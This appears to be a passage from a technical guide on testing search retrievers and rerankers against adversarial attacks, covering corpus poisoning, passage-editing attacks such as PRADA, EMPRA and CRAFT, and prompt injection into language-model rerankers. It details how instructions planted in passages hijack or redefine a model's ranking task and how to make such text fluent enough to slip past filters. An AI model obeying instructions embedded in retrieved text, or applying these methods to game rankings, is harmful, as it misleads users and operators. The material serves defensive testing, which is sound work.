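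Ben-Tov and Sharif's evidence that inner-product models are more vulnerable comes mostly from the two Contrievers, so it does not establish that inner products are dangerous in general. Without the Contrievers, the average rate for ten passages on a topic is 58% for the two remaining inner-product models and 52% for the five cosine models. Arctic and E5, which use cosine, did worse than both of those inner-product models. ANCE uses an inner product, but its last layer normalizes the output, so its vectors probably have nearly equal lengths, and the attack raised the average score for a known query only from 698 to 719. A tester can therefore learn more from the spread of vector lengths than from the name of the scoring function.

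Among models that compare only the directions of vectors, researchers link vulnerability to how evenly the vectors spread out. In some models, even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity because the vectors crowd into a narrow cone. Ben-Tov and Sharif observed this crowding in E5, which was easier to poison than MiniLM, whose vectors spread more widely. The intuition is that one passage can be close to many queries if the queries are close together. The 2026 study by Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 on MS MARCO between the average cosine similarity of random passages and the attack's success.

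That correlation is weak support, because it covers only seven retrievers, four of them with success rates below 1%. It depends almost entirely on BGE-M3, DIVER and ReasonEmbed. A theoretical objection is that crowding can change a great deal without making the attack easier, because ordinary passages crowd toward the queries too, and an adversarial passage has to outscore them. Suppose a model uses inner products, and someone adds the same large vector to every passage vector, including the adversarial ones. The average cosine between passages rises sharply, but for any given query, every passage's score changes by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same.

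A better way to test whether crowding causes this vulnerability would be to change the geometry and repeat the attack. The 2026 study retrained the smallest Qwen3 model with a penalty on crowding, which reduced the average cosine on FiQA from 0.801 to 0.139 without any loss of search quality. The retrained model was no more stable when users misspelled or reworded their queries. The study did not run the poisoning attack on the retrained model, so the causal claim remains untested.

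A tester can check a retriever's geometry without writing any adversarial text, as Ben-Tov and Sharif do with a simulated attack. They cluster the attacker's queries, treat each cluster's mean vector as if it were a passage, and count how many held-out queries would return one of these vectors in the top ten. For inner-product models, they set the vectors' length to the 99th percentile of ordinary passage vectors. GASLITE achieved most of the simulated attack's success on every retriever they compared, which suggests that differences in vulnerability between models come more from where the vectors lie than from the difficulty of finding words.

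The simulation needs only the saved scores and a clustering program, so it can run before any computationally heavy search. A real attack can exceed the simulated rate by finding vectors that are longer or better placed than the mean, as happened with Contriever. If the simulated rate is high but the real attack fails, the tester should check whether the search was too weak before concluding that the retriever is robust. A low simulated rate on general queries is more reassuring, but the tester should repeat the simulation for each topic that someone might pay to influence.

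## Testing a reranker against edits to a chosen passage

A cross-encoder's score depends on both the query and the passage, so attackers usually work on one query and one target passage at a time. The target is already among the candidates but ranks too low for users to see. The attacker tries to move it into the top ten by editing it within a limit, such as twenty swapped words or one extra sentence.

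Most recent tests use the Easy-5 targets (ranks 51 to 100) and Hard-5 targets (ranks 996 to 1,000) described earlier. An Easy-5 target is usually on the right subject. For the query "Can anyone take prenatal vitamins?", one target at rank 91 lists the nutrients that pregnant women need but doesn't cover who may take the vitamins. A Hard-5 target may share only a few words with the query. In one failed attempt, the query was about the length of a day on Venus and the target was about waiting times, in days, at disability hearing offices.

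### Synonym substitution with PRADA

PRADA, the attack by Wu and colleagues, replaces up to 20 words of a passage with synonyms. The attacker sees only the order of the victim's results, so they first train a surrogate using the procedure described earlier.

The surrogate starts as a BERT model with no training in search. Wu and colleagues sent the benchmark's test queries to the victim, another BERT model, and recorded how it ordered BM25's top 100 passages for each query. They treated only the victim's top passage as relevant and set the margin to 1, so the surrogate should score that passage at least 1 point above each of the others. Suppose the victim ranks A above B and C, and the surrogate scores them 1.2, 1.5 and −0.3. The pair A and B adds 1 − 1.2 + 1.5 = 1.3 to the loss, and the pair A and C adds nothing because A already leads C by 1.5, more than the margin. The next update therefore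 raises A's score and lowers B's.

Only one passage per list was marked as relevant, so the surrogate's training data didn't show whether the victim ranked a passage 20th or 90th. The surrogate's search quality was still close to the victim's, with an MRR@10 of 0.331 against 0.344.

The attacker then looks for a change $p$ to the target $d$ that lowers this loss, where $f_s$ is the surrogate's score and $d'$ runs over the other passages in the list:

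$$L(q,d+p)=\sum_{d'}\max\bigl(0,\;1-f_s(q,d+p)+f_s(q,d')\bigr)$$

The search has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each token's vector, and keep the 20 tokens with the largest gradients. Changes to these tokens should affect the score most.
2. Move the vectors of those tokens against the gradient, three times. The results rarely match real words, but they show the direction in which each word should change.
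3. List the synonyms of each word, using a separate set of word vectors in which only synonyms lie close together. A synonym needs a cosine similarity of at least 0.5.
4. Put the synonym nearest to the shifted vector into the passage and check the new rank with the victim. Keep the swap if the rank improved, and go on to the next word.

(In step 4, the paper's text compares synonyms with the shifted vector, but its printed algorithm compares them with the original word's vector. Anyone who reimplements the attack should check the code.)

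PRADA's 91.4% success rate comes from 200 development queries with nine target passages each, one from each block of ten ranks between 11 and 100. The attack changed 7.8% of the words in these passages. The paper's ablations suggest that the surrogate contributed little to the success rate. Moving the vectors in random directions in step 2 still raised 90.2% of targets, and choosing words at random in step 1 raised 87.1%. Replacing every important word with the nearest word regardless of meaning, without checking ranks, raised only 47.8%.

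That last variant drops both the synonym rule and the rank check, so its result doesn't show the effect of each. The rank check is probably more important. If each swap had a 10% chance of improving the rank, an attacker who tried 20 independent swaps and kept those that worked would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. PRADA is therefore partly a trial-and-error attack on the victim, and a tester should count each trial as a victim call.

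A cruder method did better by the same measure. When Wu and colleagues replaced 20 consecutive words with words from the query, 99.5% of the targets rose in the ranking, although this changed 24% of the text.

### Adding a word, a few tokens or the whole query

The single-word attack by Karmakar and colleagues makes the smallest edit. Its strongest version, which uses gradients to choose the word's position, raised the rank of about the same share of targets as PRADA, though the two attacks were tested on different queries and targets.

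Brittle-BERT and PAT insert a *trigger*, a short string of tokens that raises the score, at the start of the passage. Brittle-BERT finds its tokens with HotFlip, the gradient method behind most corpus poisoning. Its triggers are usually strings of broken words, some of them fragments of the query. PAT also favors triggers that read fluently and that BERT scores as a natural lead-in to the passage. This restricts its choice of tokens, and PAT promotes far fewer passages than Brittle-BERT.

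Both attacks need a model to score candidate triggers, either a surrogate that imitates the victim or a generic ranking model trained on other data. *EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) compared the two options on 10,000 targets from 1,000 random development queries. The victim was MiniLM, a small cross-encoder.

They also tested the lazy attack, which copies the query to the front of the passage. It needs no scorer, yet it put 86.9% of Easy-5 targets and 47.8% of Hard-5 targets in the top ten. None of the attacks with a generic scorer did as well. When GPT-4 was asked to rewrite the passage to rank highly, the figures were 65.0% and 28.7%. A copied query adds no information, so the reranker is clearly wrong to promote these passages, though an operator could easily filter them out.

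### Adding a sentence or rewriting the passage

IDEM uses the language model BART to write up to 500 short sentences that link the query to the passage. A scorer then picks the one that best combines relevance with fluency, and the attacker adds it to the passage.

EMPRA, the attack in the 2024 paper, starts from the passage's own sentences. It turns a sentence into a vector and moves the vector toward an anchor text that suits the query. The anchor can be the query itself, the top-ranked passage, or the sentence of that passage that is most similar to the one under attack. With $E$ as the sentence vector and $A$ as the anchor's vector, each step is

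$$E\leftarrow E+0.1\cdot\text{clip}\bigl(\nabla_E\cos(E,A),\,-0.01,\,0.01\bigr)$$

The clip limits each coordinate's change to 0.001 per step, or 0.025 over the 25 steps, so the vector stays close to the original sentence's. A second component turns the vector back into text by revising a draft until its vector is close to the target, much like the embedding inversion described earlier. The attacker tries the new sentences at every position in the passage and makes the final choice by giving equal weight to the scorer's relevance score and BERT's estimate of how well the sentence fits its neighbors.

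AttChain makes larger changes. A language model rewrites parts of the passage in five steps, using higher-ranked competitors as examples. After each step, the victim ranks the new versions, and the attack continues from a successful one. The attacker doesn't need a surrogate but must have access to the victim throughout. The rewriting can also change the message the attacker wanted people to read.

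### CRAFT

CRAFT trains a language model to write the extra sentence. *Led to Mislead*, by Bigdeli and colleagues, describes three stages, all guided by the victim model's rankings.

The first stage collects examples. For each target, the language model Qwen3-32B reads the query, the passage and the victim's top five results. It picks 10 to 15 words that are typical of the query and those results, and writes sentences that use at least five of them. It is instructed not to answer the query. A program inserts each sentence at every sentence boundary, and the victim ranks each edited passage. If no edited passage reaches the top ten, the model is given its best attempts and tries again, for up to five rounds.

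Across all 1,000 queries, the best sentences put 62.2% of Easy-5 targets and 29.1% of Hard-5 targets in the top ten. For 63% of the Easy-5 targets, the best position was the start of the passage, so a test that only appends text at the end would understate the risk. The researchers kept the 5,580 examples that passed the filter described earlier.

In the second stage, a language model $\pi$ learns to reproduce the successful sentences $s^*$ by minimizing $-\log\pi(s^*\mid q,C,d)$, where $C$ is the top five results. The researchers trained two models, QwQ-32B and a 70-billion-parameter model based on Llama. The Llama-based model did better overall, and the CRAFT figures below are for that model unless a table names QwQ-32B.

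The third stage is direct preference optimization, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse outputs. The trained model writes several sentences for a target, and the victim ranks the results. The preferred sentence $s^+$ has the best rank within the top ten, and the rejected sentence $s^-$ has the best rank outside it. If the sentences lead to ranks 4, 9, 13 and 60, the pair is 4 and 13. The loss for one pair is

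$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\log\pi(s^+)-\log\pi(s^-)]\bigr),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the model gives the preferred sentence a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −18. The loss is 0.80. If training reverses the two values, the loss falls to 0.60. (The standard method also compares both probabilities with those of the model before this stage, which keeps it from drifting too far. The printed formula leaves that out.)

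On the test queries, this last stage raised the top-10 rate from 25.6% to 44.5% for Easy-5 and from 9.2% to 22.2% for Hard-5. Without it, CRAFT would have done worse than IDEM on Easy-5.

One of the paper's examples uses the query "learn how to fill out income tax return". The target passage, which started at rank 72, is about a form for employees' business expenses. CRAFT added a general remark about checking each section of a tax return carefully to the front of the passage, and it moved to rank 4. IDEM moved the same passage to rank 60, EMPRA to 25 and AttChain to 17.

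The researchers also had a language model explain 200 failures, 100 each from Easy-5 and Hard-5. It attributed 40 of the Easy-5 failures to sentences that repeated the passage, and 67 of the Hard-5 failures to mismatched topics. In one case the query was "what is a straddle", the passage described gymnastics, and the new sentence defined a financial strategy. These explanations are plausible but untested. A tester could correct the supposed fault, in this case by writing about the gymnastic straddle, and score the passage again.

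### The 2026 comparison

*Led to Mislead* compares CRAFT with the six earlier attacks on 200 development queries, with MiniLM as the victim model. "Tokens changed" is the average number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced in an Easy-5 target.

| Attack | Easy-5: rise | Easy-5: top 10 | Easy-5: average gain | Hard-5: top 10 | Hard-5: top 50 | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 59.8% | 1.2% | 13.4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.1 |
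| PAT | 46.8% | 1.4% | −3.3 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 6.3 |
| Brittle-BERT | 76.3% | 12.9% | 22.6 | 4.2% | 23.4% | 11.6 |
| IDEM | 97.3% | 32.1% | 49.3 | 8.3% | 34.5% | 11.6 |
| AttChain | 92.1% | 34.5% | 47.9 | 12.2% | 42.4% | 38.8 |
| EMPRA | 99.4% | 43.5% | 57.6 | 10.7% | 40.8% | 29.8 |
| CRAFT (QwQ) | 97.2% | 37.0% | 54.5 | 15.3% | 57.1% | 19.1 |
| CRAFT (Llama) | 99.4% | 44.5% | 59.7 | 22.2% | 70.5% | 19.9 |

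PRADA raises most of its Easy-5 targets but puts hardly any on the first page. PAT pushes its targets down the ranking on average. The attacks that add or rewrite whole sentences are stronger, probably because a sentence can bring in several words and ideas from the query at once, while a synonym has to keep the meaning of the word it replaces.

The top-10 rates of EMPRA and CRAFT on Easy-5 are too close to show which attack does better, but CRAFT has two advantages. Its sentences are a third shorter than EMPRA's, and it puts about twice as many Hard-5 targets in the top ten as any earlier attack, a statistically significant difference.

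### Why EMPRA's 96% became 44%

EMPRA puts 95.6% of Easy-5 targets in the top ten in the 2024 paper but 43.5% in the 2026 comparison, even though both tests use the same victim model and targets from the same ranks. Neither paper explains the difference, but their figures for the older attacks offer strong clues. The table gives top-10 rates for Easy-5.

| Attack | 2024 paper, scorer imitates the victim | 2024 paper, generic scorer | 2026 paper, TREC 2019 | 2026 paper, development queries |
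|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 3.5% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| PAT | 30.6% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| Brittle-BERT | 81.3% | 43.4% | 42.1% | 12.9% |
| IDEM | 87.4% | 65.3% | 63.9% | 32.1% |
| EMPRA | 95.6% | 74.3% | 78.7% | 43.5% |

Part of the gap probably comes from the scorer. Bigdeli and colleagues got the 95.6% rate by choosing sentences with a surrogate trained on the victim's rankings for 6,837 queries, which counts against their claim that EMPRA doesn't depend on a surrogate. With four generic scorers, the rate was between 74.3% and 85.2%. A surrogate trained on 200 queries gave 83.1%, so training on a small number of the victim's rankings was no better than using a good generic scorer.

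The 2026 paper doesn't name the scorer behind its EMPRA results, but its TREC figures are within five points of the generic column for all five attacks and far from the imitation column for all except PRADA. The researchers therefore very probably ran the earlier attacks with generic scorers.

The choice of queries probably explains the rest. Of the 200 queries in the 2026 test group, 125 had failed CRAFT's filter, five times the share in the original sample. All the attacks except PRADA do much worse on this group than on the unfiltered TREC queries. The TREC queries don't seem to be unusually easy, because the results in the generic column, which come from 1,000 random development queries, are almost the same.

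If EMPRA with a generic scorer succeeded on 82% of targets for queries that passed the filter and 20% for those that failed, it would score about 74% on a random sample and 43% on the test group, which fits both papers. But filtering alone can't account for a fall from 95.6%. Even if EMPRA had succeeded on every target of the 75 passing queries, its 43.5% overall would mean 9.6% on the failed ones, and it would then score only 88.7% on a random sample. Some other change must have contributed, and the scorer is the obvious candidate, although EMPRA's code may also have changed between the papers.

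The same calculation applies to CRAFT. If it does at least as well on the queries that passed as on those that failed, its 44.5% could correspond to a rate anywhere from 44.5% to 89% on random development queries. Its results on TREC, 79.5% for 2019 and 79.7% for 2020, suggest a rate in the upper part of that range. An operator who took 44.5% as the risk for an ordinary query would probably underestimate it by a wide margin. Publishing separate rates for the 75 and the 125 queries would let a reader calculate the true figure by weighting them by seven eighths and one eighth, respectively.

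### What CRAFT needs from the victim

Bigdeli and colleagues write that the finished CRAFT model needs no access to the victim, but their inference algorithm uses the victim's rankings to choose the best edited version. The main results therefore apply to an attacker who can test many versions of a passage on the victim and keep the best one.

Training needs far more access to the victim model. If the language model writes ten sentences and a passage has five possible positions, the first round alone requires 500,000 rankings for the 10,000 targets. Running them is easy when the victim model is on the tester's own machine. An outsider would have to publish each version and wait for the search engine to index it, so the realistic option is to train and select on a public reranker and hope that the result transfers to the search engine.

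The transfer experiments come close to testing that option. The researchers edited passages to attack MiniLM, then scored those passages with four other models. These include Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, the smallest of the Qwen3 retrievers discussed earlier, and RankZephyr, a language model with 7 billion parameters that reads passages in windows of 20. The table gives the share of targets in the top ten.

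| Model that ranks the edited passages | CRAFT, development, Easy-5 | CRAFT, TREC 2019, Easy-5 | EMPRA, TREC 2019, Easy-5 | CRAFT, TREC 2019, Hard-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 44.5% | 79.5% | 78.7% | 56.9% |
| ELECTRA | 43.1% | 76.2% | 75.1% | 53.7% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 43.1% | 72.3% | 68.5% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 27.6% | 53.7% | 49.9% | 26.5% |
| RankZephyr | 19.0% | 41.1% | 32.1% | 23.5% |

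The edits lose little of their effect on ELECTRA and DistilRoBERTa, which are also cross-encoders trained on MS MARCO. So the undeclared access makes less difference than it might seem, at least when the attacker owns a similar model. The drop is much larger for the other two. Even so, about two in five Easy-5 targets reached RankZephyr's first page on the TREC queries, with ordinary sentences that give the model no instructions. (Attacks that do give it instructions need a test of their own.)

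These transfer rates have a small flaw because the targets came from MiniLM's ranks 51 to 100, and another model may have placed some of them in the top ten before any edit. There can't have been many, because PAT's top-10 rate on the development queries is about 1% for each of the four models. A tester can avoid the problem by choosing new targets from each model's own ranking.

A tester can measure how much access to the victim reranker helps an attack by running CRAFT on the same targets in three ways: with one unscreened sentence at the start of the passage, with the best of 50 versions as scored by a public reranker, and with the best of 50 as scored by the victim.

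### When the edited passage deserves its new rank

An edit can make an irrelevant passage relevant, in which case its higher rank is correct. A rank-based success rate counts that passage the same as a string of broken words that reaches the same position.

EMPRA is especially prone to this problem because one of its anchors is the top-ranked passage, which often contains the answer. For the prenatal vitamins query, EMPRA added a sentence saying that anyone can take them during pregnancy, and the passage moved from rank 91 to rank 1. IDEM added a sentence saying that children cannot take them, and the passage reached rank 2. Each sentence gives a kind of answer that the original passage lacked, and the reranker cannot check whether either is true.

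CRAFT's rule against answering the query should prevent this, but it is only an instruction to the language model, which doesn't always follow it. *Led to Mislead* prints six examples of failed attacks, and in at least three of them the new sentence answers the question. For "what county is toledo oh in?", it correctly names Lucas County. For "what is oxycodone", it explains that oxycodone is a prescribed opioid. In the third, it defines a straddle. These passages missed the top ten, but some of the successful ones may also contain answers, and the paper doesn't report how many do.

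A tester can separate deserved promotions from undeserved ones by having people grade each passage before and after the edit, without telling them which version they are reading or where it ranked. Suppose 44 of 100 irrelevant targets enter the top ten and the graders find that 14 of them now answer the query. The other 30 promotions are undeserved, so the reranker's error should be reported as 30% of all targets. Grading only the passages that reached the top ten keeps the work manageable.

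Two further checks need no graders. The first is to replace the answer in the new sentence with a wrong one and score the passage again. In the Toledo example, the tester could change "Lucas" to "Ottawa", the county that contains Port Clinton, the subject of the target passage. If the rank hardly moves, the reranker is responding to the form of an answer and not its content. The second check is to score the new sentence as a passage by itself. If it ranks about as high as the whole edited passage, the original text adds almost nothing to the score, and the attacker could probably attach the same sentence to any message.

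A passage can also answer the query and still serve the attacker. The wiki editor from the earlier example could write one accurate sentence about diabetes treatment and follow it with a product recommendation. Graders who judge only relevance would approve of the passage's high rank, so graders should also record whether it contains anything the operator wouldn't want to promote.

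## Testing language-model rerankers against embedded instructions

CRAFT's sentences worked on RankZephyr even though they contained no instructions. But a language-model reranker follows the instructions in its prompt, and the prompt includes the passages, so an attacker can also write an instruction into a passage and hope the model follows it. This is called prompt injection.

### Three ways to rank with a language model

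Language models can rank well without any special training. On the 43 judged TREC queries of 2019, *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* reports an nDCG@10 of 0.756 for GPT-4 and 0.705 for a BERT cross-encoder. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, test three designs in which the model compares passages:

- **Pairwise:** the prompt contains two passages, and the model names the more relevant one. Comparing every pair among 100 candidates would take 4,950 prompts, so a sorting algorithm usually picks the pairs.
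- **Listwise:** the model puts a whole numbered list in order, using the sliding window described earlier if the list is long.
- **Setwise:** the prompt contains a small set, such as four passages, and the model names only the best. A sorting method called heapsort arranges the candidates in a tree and moves the winner of each comparison up a level.

Every prompt that includes a passage is another opportunity for its embedded instruction to affect the ranking. If each setwise comparison covers one passage and the three directly below it in a tree, 100 candidates fill five levels, and a passage at the bottom can reach first place by winning four comparisons.

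### Why an instruction inside a passage can work

A cross-encoder's task is fixed by training, so it has no written instructions to override, and it can only output a score. A language-model reranker reads the operator's instructions and the passages as one sequence of tokens. In *The Ranking Blind Spot*, Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) suggest two ways this can go wrong. The model may fail to tell where the passage ends and the operator's instructions resume, or it may see two conflicting instructions and follow the wrong one.

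This doesn't make cross-encoders safe from inserted text in general. *Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin) found that retrievers, rerankers and language models used as relevance judges were all highly vulnerable to simple insertions, such as query terms added to an arbitrary passage.

Qian and colleagues wrote two kinds of attack text, both of which place a marker in the target passage. The *redirection* attack (which the paper calls decision objective hijacking) replaces the task by instructing the model to stop judging relevance and report which passage has the marker. The *redefinition* attack (decision criteria hijacking) keeps the task but changes the standard, so that the marked passage counts as most relevant whatever it contains. Redirection text must specify the answer format the operator's software expects, so the attacker needs to know the ranking design. The same redefinition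 text works with all three designs.

### The test procedure

Both studies use the judged TREC queries of 2019 and 2020. Yin and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. Take a query and some passages with different NIST grades: two for pairwise ranking, four for the other designs. Present each pair in both orders, and shuffle the sets of four.
2. Let the model rank the unmodified passages.
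3. Choose a passage that the model did not put first, and add the attack text at its start or end.
4. Rank the same passages again. The attack succeeds if the edited passage now comes first.

In their appendix, Qian and colleagues describe the pairwise target as the passage with the lower grade. This is also the passage the model doesn't choose without an embedded instruction, provided its choice agrees with the assessors.

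Each success rate comes from up to 4,096 trials, but the 2019 trials cover at most 43 queries, so a gap of a few points between two models means little. The results seem stable across query sets, since the 2019 and 2020 rates have a correlation of 0.995.

An attack's success rate depends on which trials are counted. Both studies count only trials in which the model gave a valid answer, and attack text can break the answer's format. Qian and colleagues report that redirection succeeded 94.9% of the time against Gemma-3-27B in listwise ranking, but this is 243 successes out of only 256 valid answers. Yin and colleagues traced these invalid answers to an error in the original listwise attack text and corrected it with the original researchers' help. Even after the correction, Llama-3.3-70B gave only 2,919 valid answers in 4,096 trials. The attack succeeded in 54.6% of the valid answers, or 39%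 of all trials. A tester should report invalid answers separately, because the operator's software must handle them.

### Success rates by design and model

The table gives the reproduction's success rates for 2019, with the attack text at the end of the passage.

| Model | Pairwise: redirect | Pairwise: redefine | Setwise: redirect | Setwise: redefine | Listwise: redirect | Listwise: redefine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
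| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% | 73.0% | 70.6% | 30.2% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7% | 8.0% | 87.2% | 83.8% | 22.1% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.0% | 98.2% | 88.9% | 96.7% | 42.5% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9% | 95.4% | 90.0% | 96.3% | 54.9% | 97.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 95.5% | 91.6% | 94.2% | 89.1% | 55.4% | 92.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1% | 70.9% | 94.9% | 90.5% | 92.8% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 54.6% | 99.9% |
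| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 40.3% | 99.8% |

In every ranking design, every model in the table fails badly against at least one kind of attack text, except that the two smallest models hold up somewhat better in listwise ranking. Testing with a single attack text can be very misleading. In pairwise ranking, redefinition succeeds against Qwen3-1.7B only 3.3% of the time, but redirection succeeds nearly every time. The 3.3% rate is also a rough control, because it shows that merely adding text to a passage rarely changes this model's choice.

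The reproduction confirms the main finding of the first study. In pairwise and setwise ranking, the two studies' success rates differ by less than 6 percentage points on average. The largest gaps are for the two smallest models. For example, redefinition in setwise ranking succeeded against Qwen3-8B 61.7% of the time in the original study and 83.8% in the reproduction. Yin and colleagues attribute the gaps to small differences in the computing set-up. It is worrying if such differences can change a success rate by 22 points, so a tester should record the software version and numerical precision, and repeat the run.

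### Whether stronger models are more vulnerable

Qian and colleagues concluded that more capable models are easier to manipulate, and the reproduction broadly supports this. In pairwise ranking, the success rate of redirection against Gemma 3 rises from 15.6% at 1 billion parameters to 61.2% at 4 billion, 95.5% at 12 billion and 99.1% at 27 billion.

The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, is an exception to this trend. Redirection worked on it in 99.9% of pairwise trials, and redefinition worked 75.3% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the next size up. Gemma's smallest model is a poor example of robustness because it can barely rank, with a clean nDCG@10 of 0.233, less than half of BM25's 0.506. A model that can't follow the operator's instructions probably can't follow the attacker's either, which may explain some of the apparent effect of size.

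Qian and colleagues, however, found the larger of two Llama-3 models more robust when they attacked the last of ten web pages for ten queries based on trending topics. Depending on the wording of the ranking prompt, the page moved by an average of 2.1 to 4.7 places with Llama-3-8B and 0.8 to 2.3 with the 70-billion-parameter version. Ten queries are too few to settle whether larger models are generally more robust.

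Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *This is an Excellent Paper*, tested newer models on a related task. They hid instructions in student and research papers and asked language models to grade them, in about 40,000 trials. The instructions raised scores by an average of only 2.6 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, compared with nearly 20 points for the older, weaker GPT-4o mini. This doesn't refute the ranking results, because grading one paper differs from choosing among passages and the attack texts were different. But it suggests that the link between capability and vulnerability may not extend beyond the models in the ranking studies, all of which date from 2025 or earlier, so an operator with a newer model needs to test that model.

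### Where the text goes

In Qian and colleagues' tests, moving the redefinition text to the start of the passage cut its pairwise success against Qwen3-32B from 95.1% to 58.8%. Their figures therefore don't fully support their claim that the attack works wherever the text sits in the passage. The reproduction showed almost the same drop, to 57.9%, though for most models the position made little difference in pairwise ranking.

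Position matters more in setwise ranking. Redefinition text at the end of the passage beat the same text at the start by about 20 points for most Qwen3 models. For Gemma 3, the gap between the two positions was 10 to 20 points with redirection text. Wanjura and colleagues found that the better position depends on the model. Gemini 3 Pro was vulnerable to text at the beginning or middle of a paper, while GPT-4o mini was vulnerable mainly to text at the end. A tester should therefore try placing the text at both the start and the end.

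Passage length may also affect how often the attacks succeed. In Yin and colleagues' tests, they succeeded most often on DBpedia, whose texts average 50 words, and less often on collections with longer texts. The researchers suggest that an instruction stands out more in a short text. If so, tests on MS MARCO's 56-word passages overstate the risk for a collection of long pages. But the collections also differ in other ways, so a cleaner test would be to pad the same passages with ordinary text and repeat the attack.

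### The Flan-T5 exception

Two Flan-T5 models resisted both attacks, which succeeded on average about 3% of the time in pairwise and setwise ranking. Flan-T5 has an encoder that reads the whole prompt in both directions before a decoder writes the answer, while the other models read and write from left to right. Yin and colleagues think this design helps the model detect text that doesn't belong.

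Another explanation is that Flan-T5 is bad at following unfamiliar instructions. It never produced a valid answer in listwise ranking, even without an attack. A tester could distinguish between the two explanations by putting the attacker's request in the operator's prompt. If Flan-T5 can't find a marked passage when the operator asks for it, we can infer little about its design from its resistance. Flan-T5 also ranks slightly worse than the best alternatives. On the 2019 queries, its 3-billion-parameter version has an nDCG@10 of 0.69 without an attack, compared with 0.75 for Qwen3-14B.

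### The loss of ranking quality

Yin and colleagues measured the effect on a whole results list by using the setwise method to rerank BM25's top 100 passages for the 2019 queries. They added attack text to every candidate with a relevance grade of 0 and left the relevant passages unchanged. The table gives nDCG@10 for six of the fifteen models.

| Model | Clean | Redirect, end | Redirect, start | Redefine, end | Redefine, start |
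|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The paper reports that the average score falls from 0.658 to 0.295, or by 55%. That average includes the two Flan-T5 models, which lost nothing, and the small Gemma model, which could not rank even without the attack. For the other twelve models, the average falls by two thirds, from 0.69 to 0.23. In 47 of their 48 attacked settings, BM25's order would have been better than the reranker's.

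Qian and colleagues ran the same kind of test and found similar damage. Llama-3-70B's nDCG@10 fell from 0.743 to 0.074 on the 2019 queries and from 0.698 to 0.019 on the 2020 queries.

These figures are for a worst case in which the attacker knows which candidates are irrelevant and can edit all of them. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this is unlikely in practice. A tester worried about a single attacker should edit one target at a time and report the top-10 rate, as in the cross-encoder tests.

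The reproduction tests full reranking only with the setwise method, and the first study doesn't say which method it used. The listwise success rates in both studies come from lists of four passages, so they don't show how often an instruction would move a passage up through nine windows of 20 passages.

### Optimized text that reads like a description

A filter could look for commands addressed to a model. Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, try to avoid commands by searching for a short, natural-sounding addition that has the same effect. Their attacker needs the weights of a language model and adds one token at a time to a product description. Each candidate token $x$ gets a combined loss:

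$$L(x)=w_{\text{tar}}\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p(y_t\mid c,x,y_{<t})\right)+w_{\text{read}}\bigl(-\log p(x\mid d,a)\bigr)$$

Here $y$ is the target product's name, which is $m$ tokens long, and $c$ is the ranking prompt with the additions so far. The first term is low when the model is likely to begin its ranking with the target. The second is low when $x$ is a natural continuation of the description $d$ and the already added tokens $a$.

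The search has two stages. The first uses gradients to shortlist 512 tokens, and the second computes the exact loss for each and draws one at random, favoring low losses. The weight on fluency changes from token to token:

$$w_{\text{read}}=\beta\,\frac{H_{\max}-H}{H_{\max}}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next word. Fluency counts for more when $H$ is low, because the model is confident about the next word and an odd one would stand out. When many words would fit, the attack has more freedom to choose one that helps the ranking.

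Xing and colleagues tested 30-token additions on product lists, not on MS MARCO. The target's average rank in a list of ten was between 2.4 and 5.3, depending on the model and product type, compared with 5.5 by chance. With Llama-3.1-8B, the full method gave an average rank of 3.69. The rank was 5.01 without the fluency term and 5.81 with only the fluency term, so fluency made the attack more effective as well as hiding it.

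The additions transferred well to three other small open models, but on GPT-5.1 the average rank was 5.76, no better than chance. The method also tends to reuse stock phrases across products, which a search for duplicate phrases could detect.

### Getting the passage retrieved

All of these tests give the edited passage directly to the reranker. In a real system the retriever has to select it first, and the added text can make that less likely. If an instruction doubles the length of an average MS MARCO passage, a query word that occurs once contributes 44% of its maximum to the BM25 score instead of 53%, with the settings used earlier. A dense retriever encodes the instruction and the rest of the passage in one vector, so the instruction may pull that vector away from the query. In product search, *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a fixed instruction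 left only 50.5% of targets in BM25's top ten and 68.0% in a dense retriever's.

Copying query words into the passage could offset the loss, but it would limit the attack to particular queries. To include the retrieval step, a tester should index the edited passage, rerun the retriever and count every target that drops out of the candidate list as a failure. The same run should include harmless text of equal length and a CRAFT sentence as baselines, because an embedded instruction is worth the risk of being caught only if it does better than an ordinary sentence.

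## Testing a system against altered queries

The attacks described so far change the passages. Search results can also go wrong because the query changes, usually without an attacker, so a tester should first establish who changed it.

### Who alters the query

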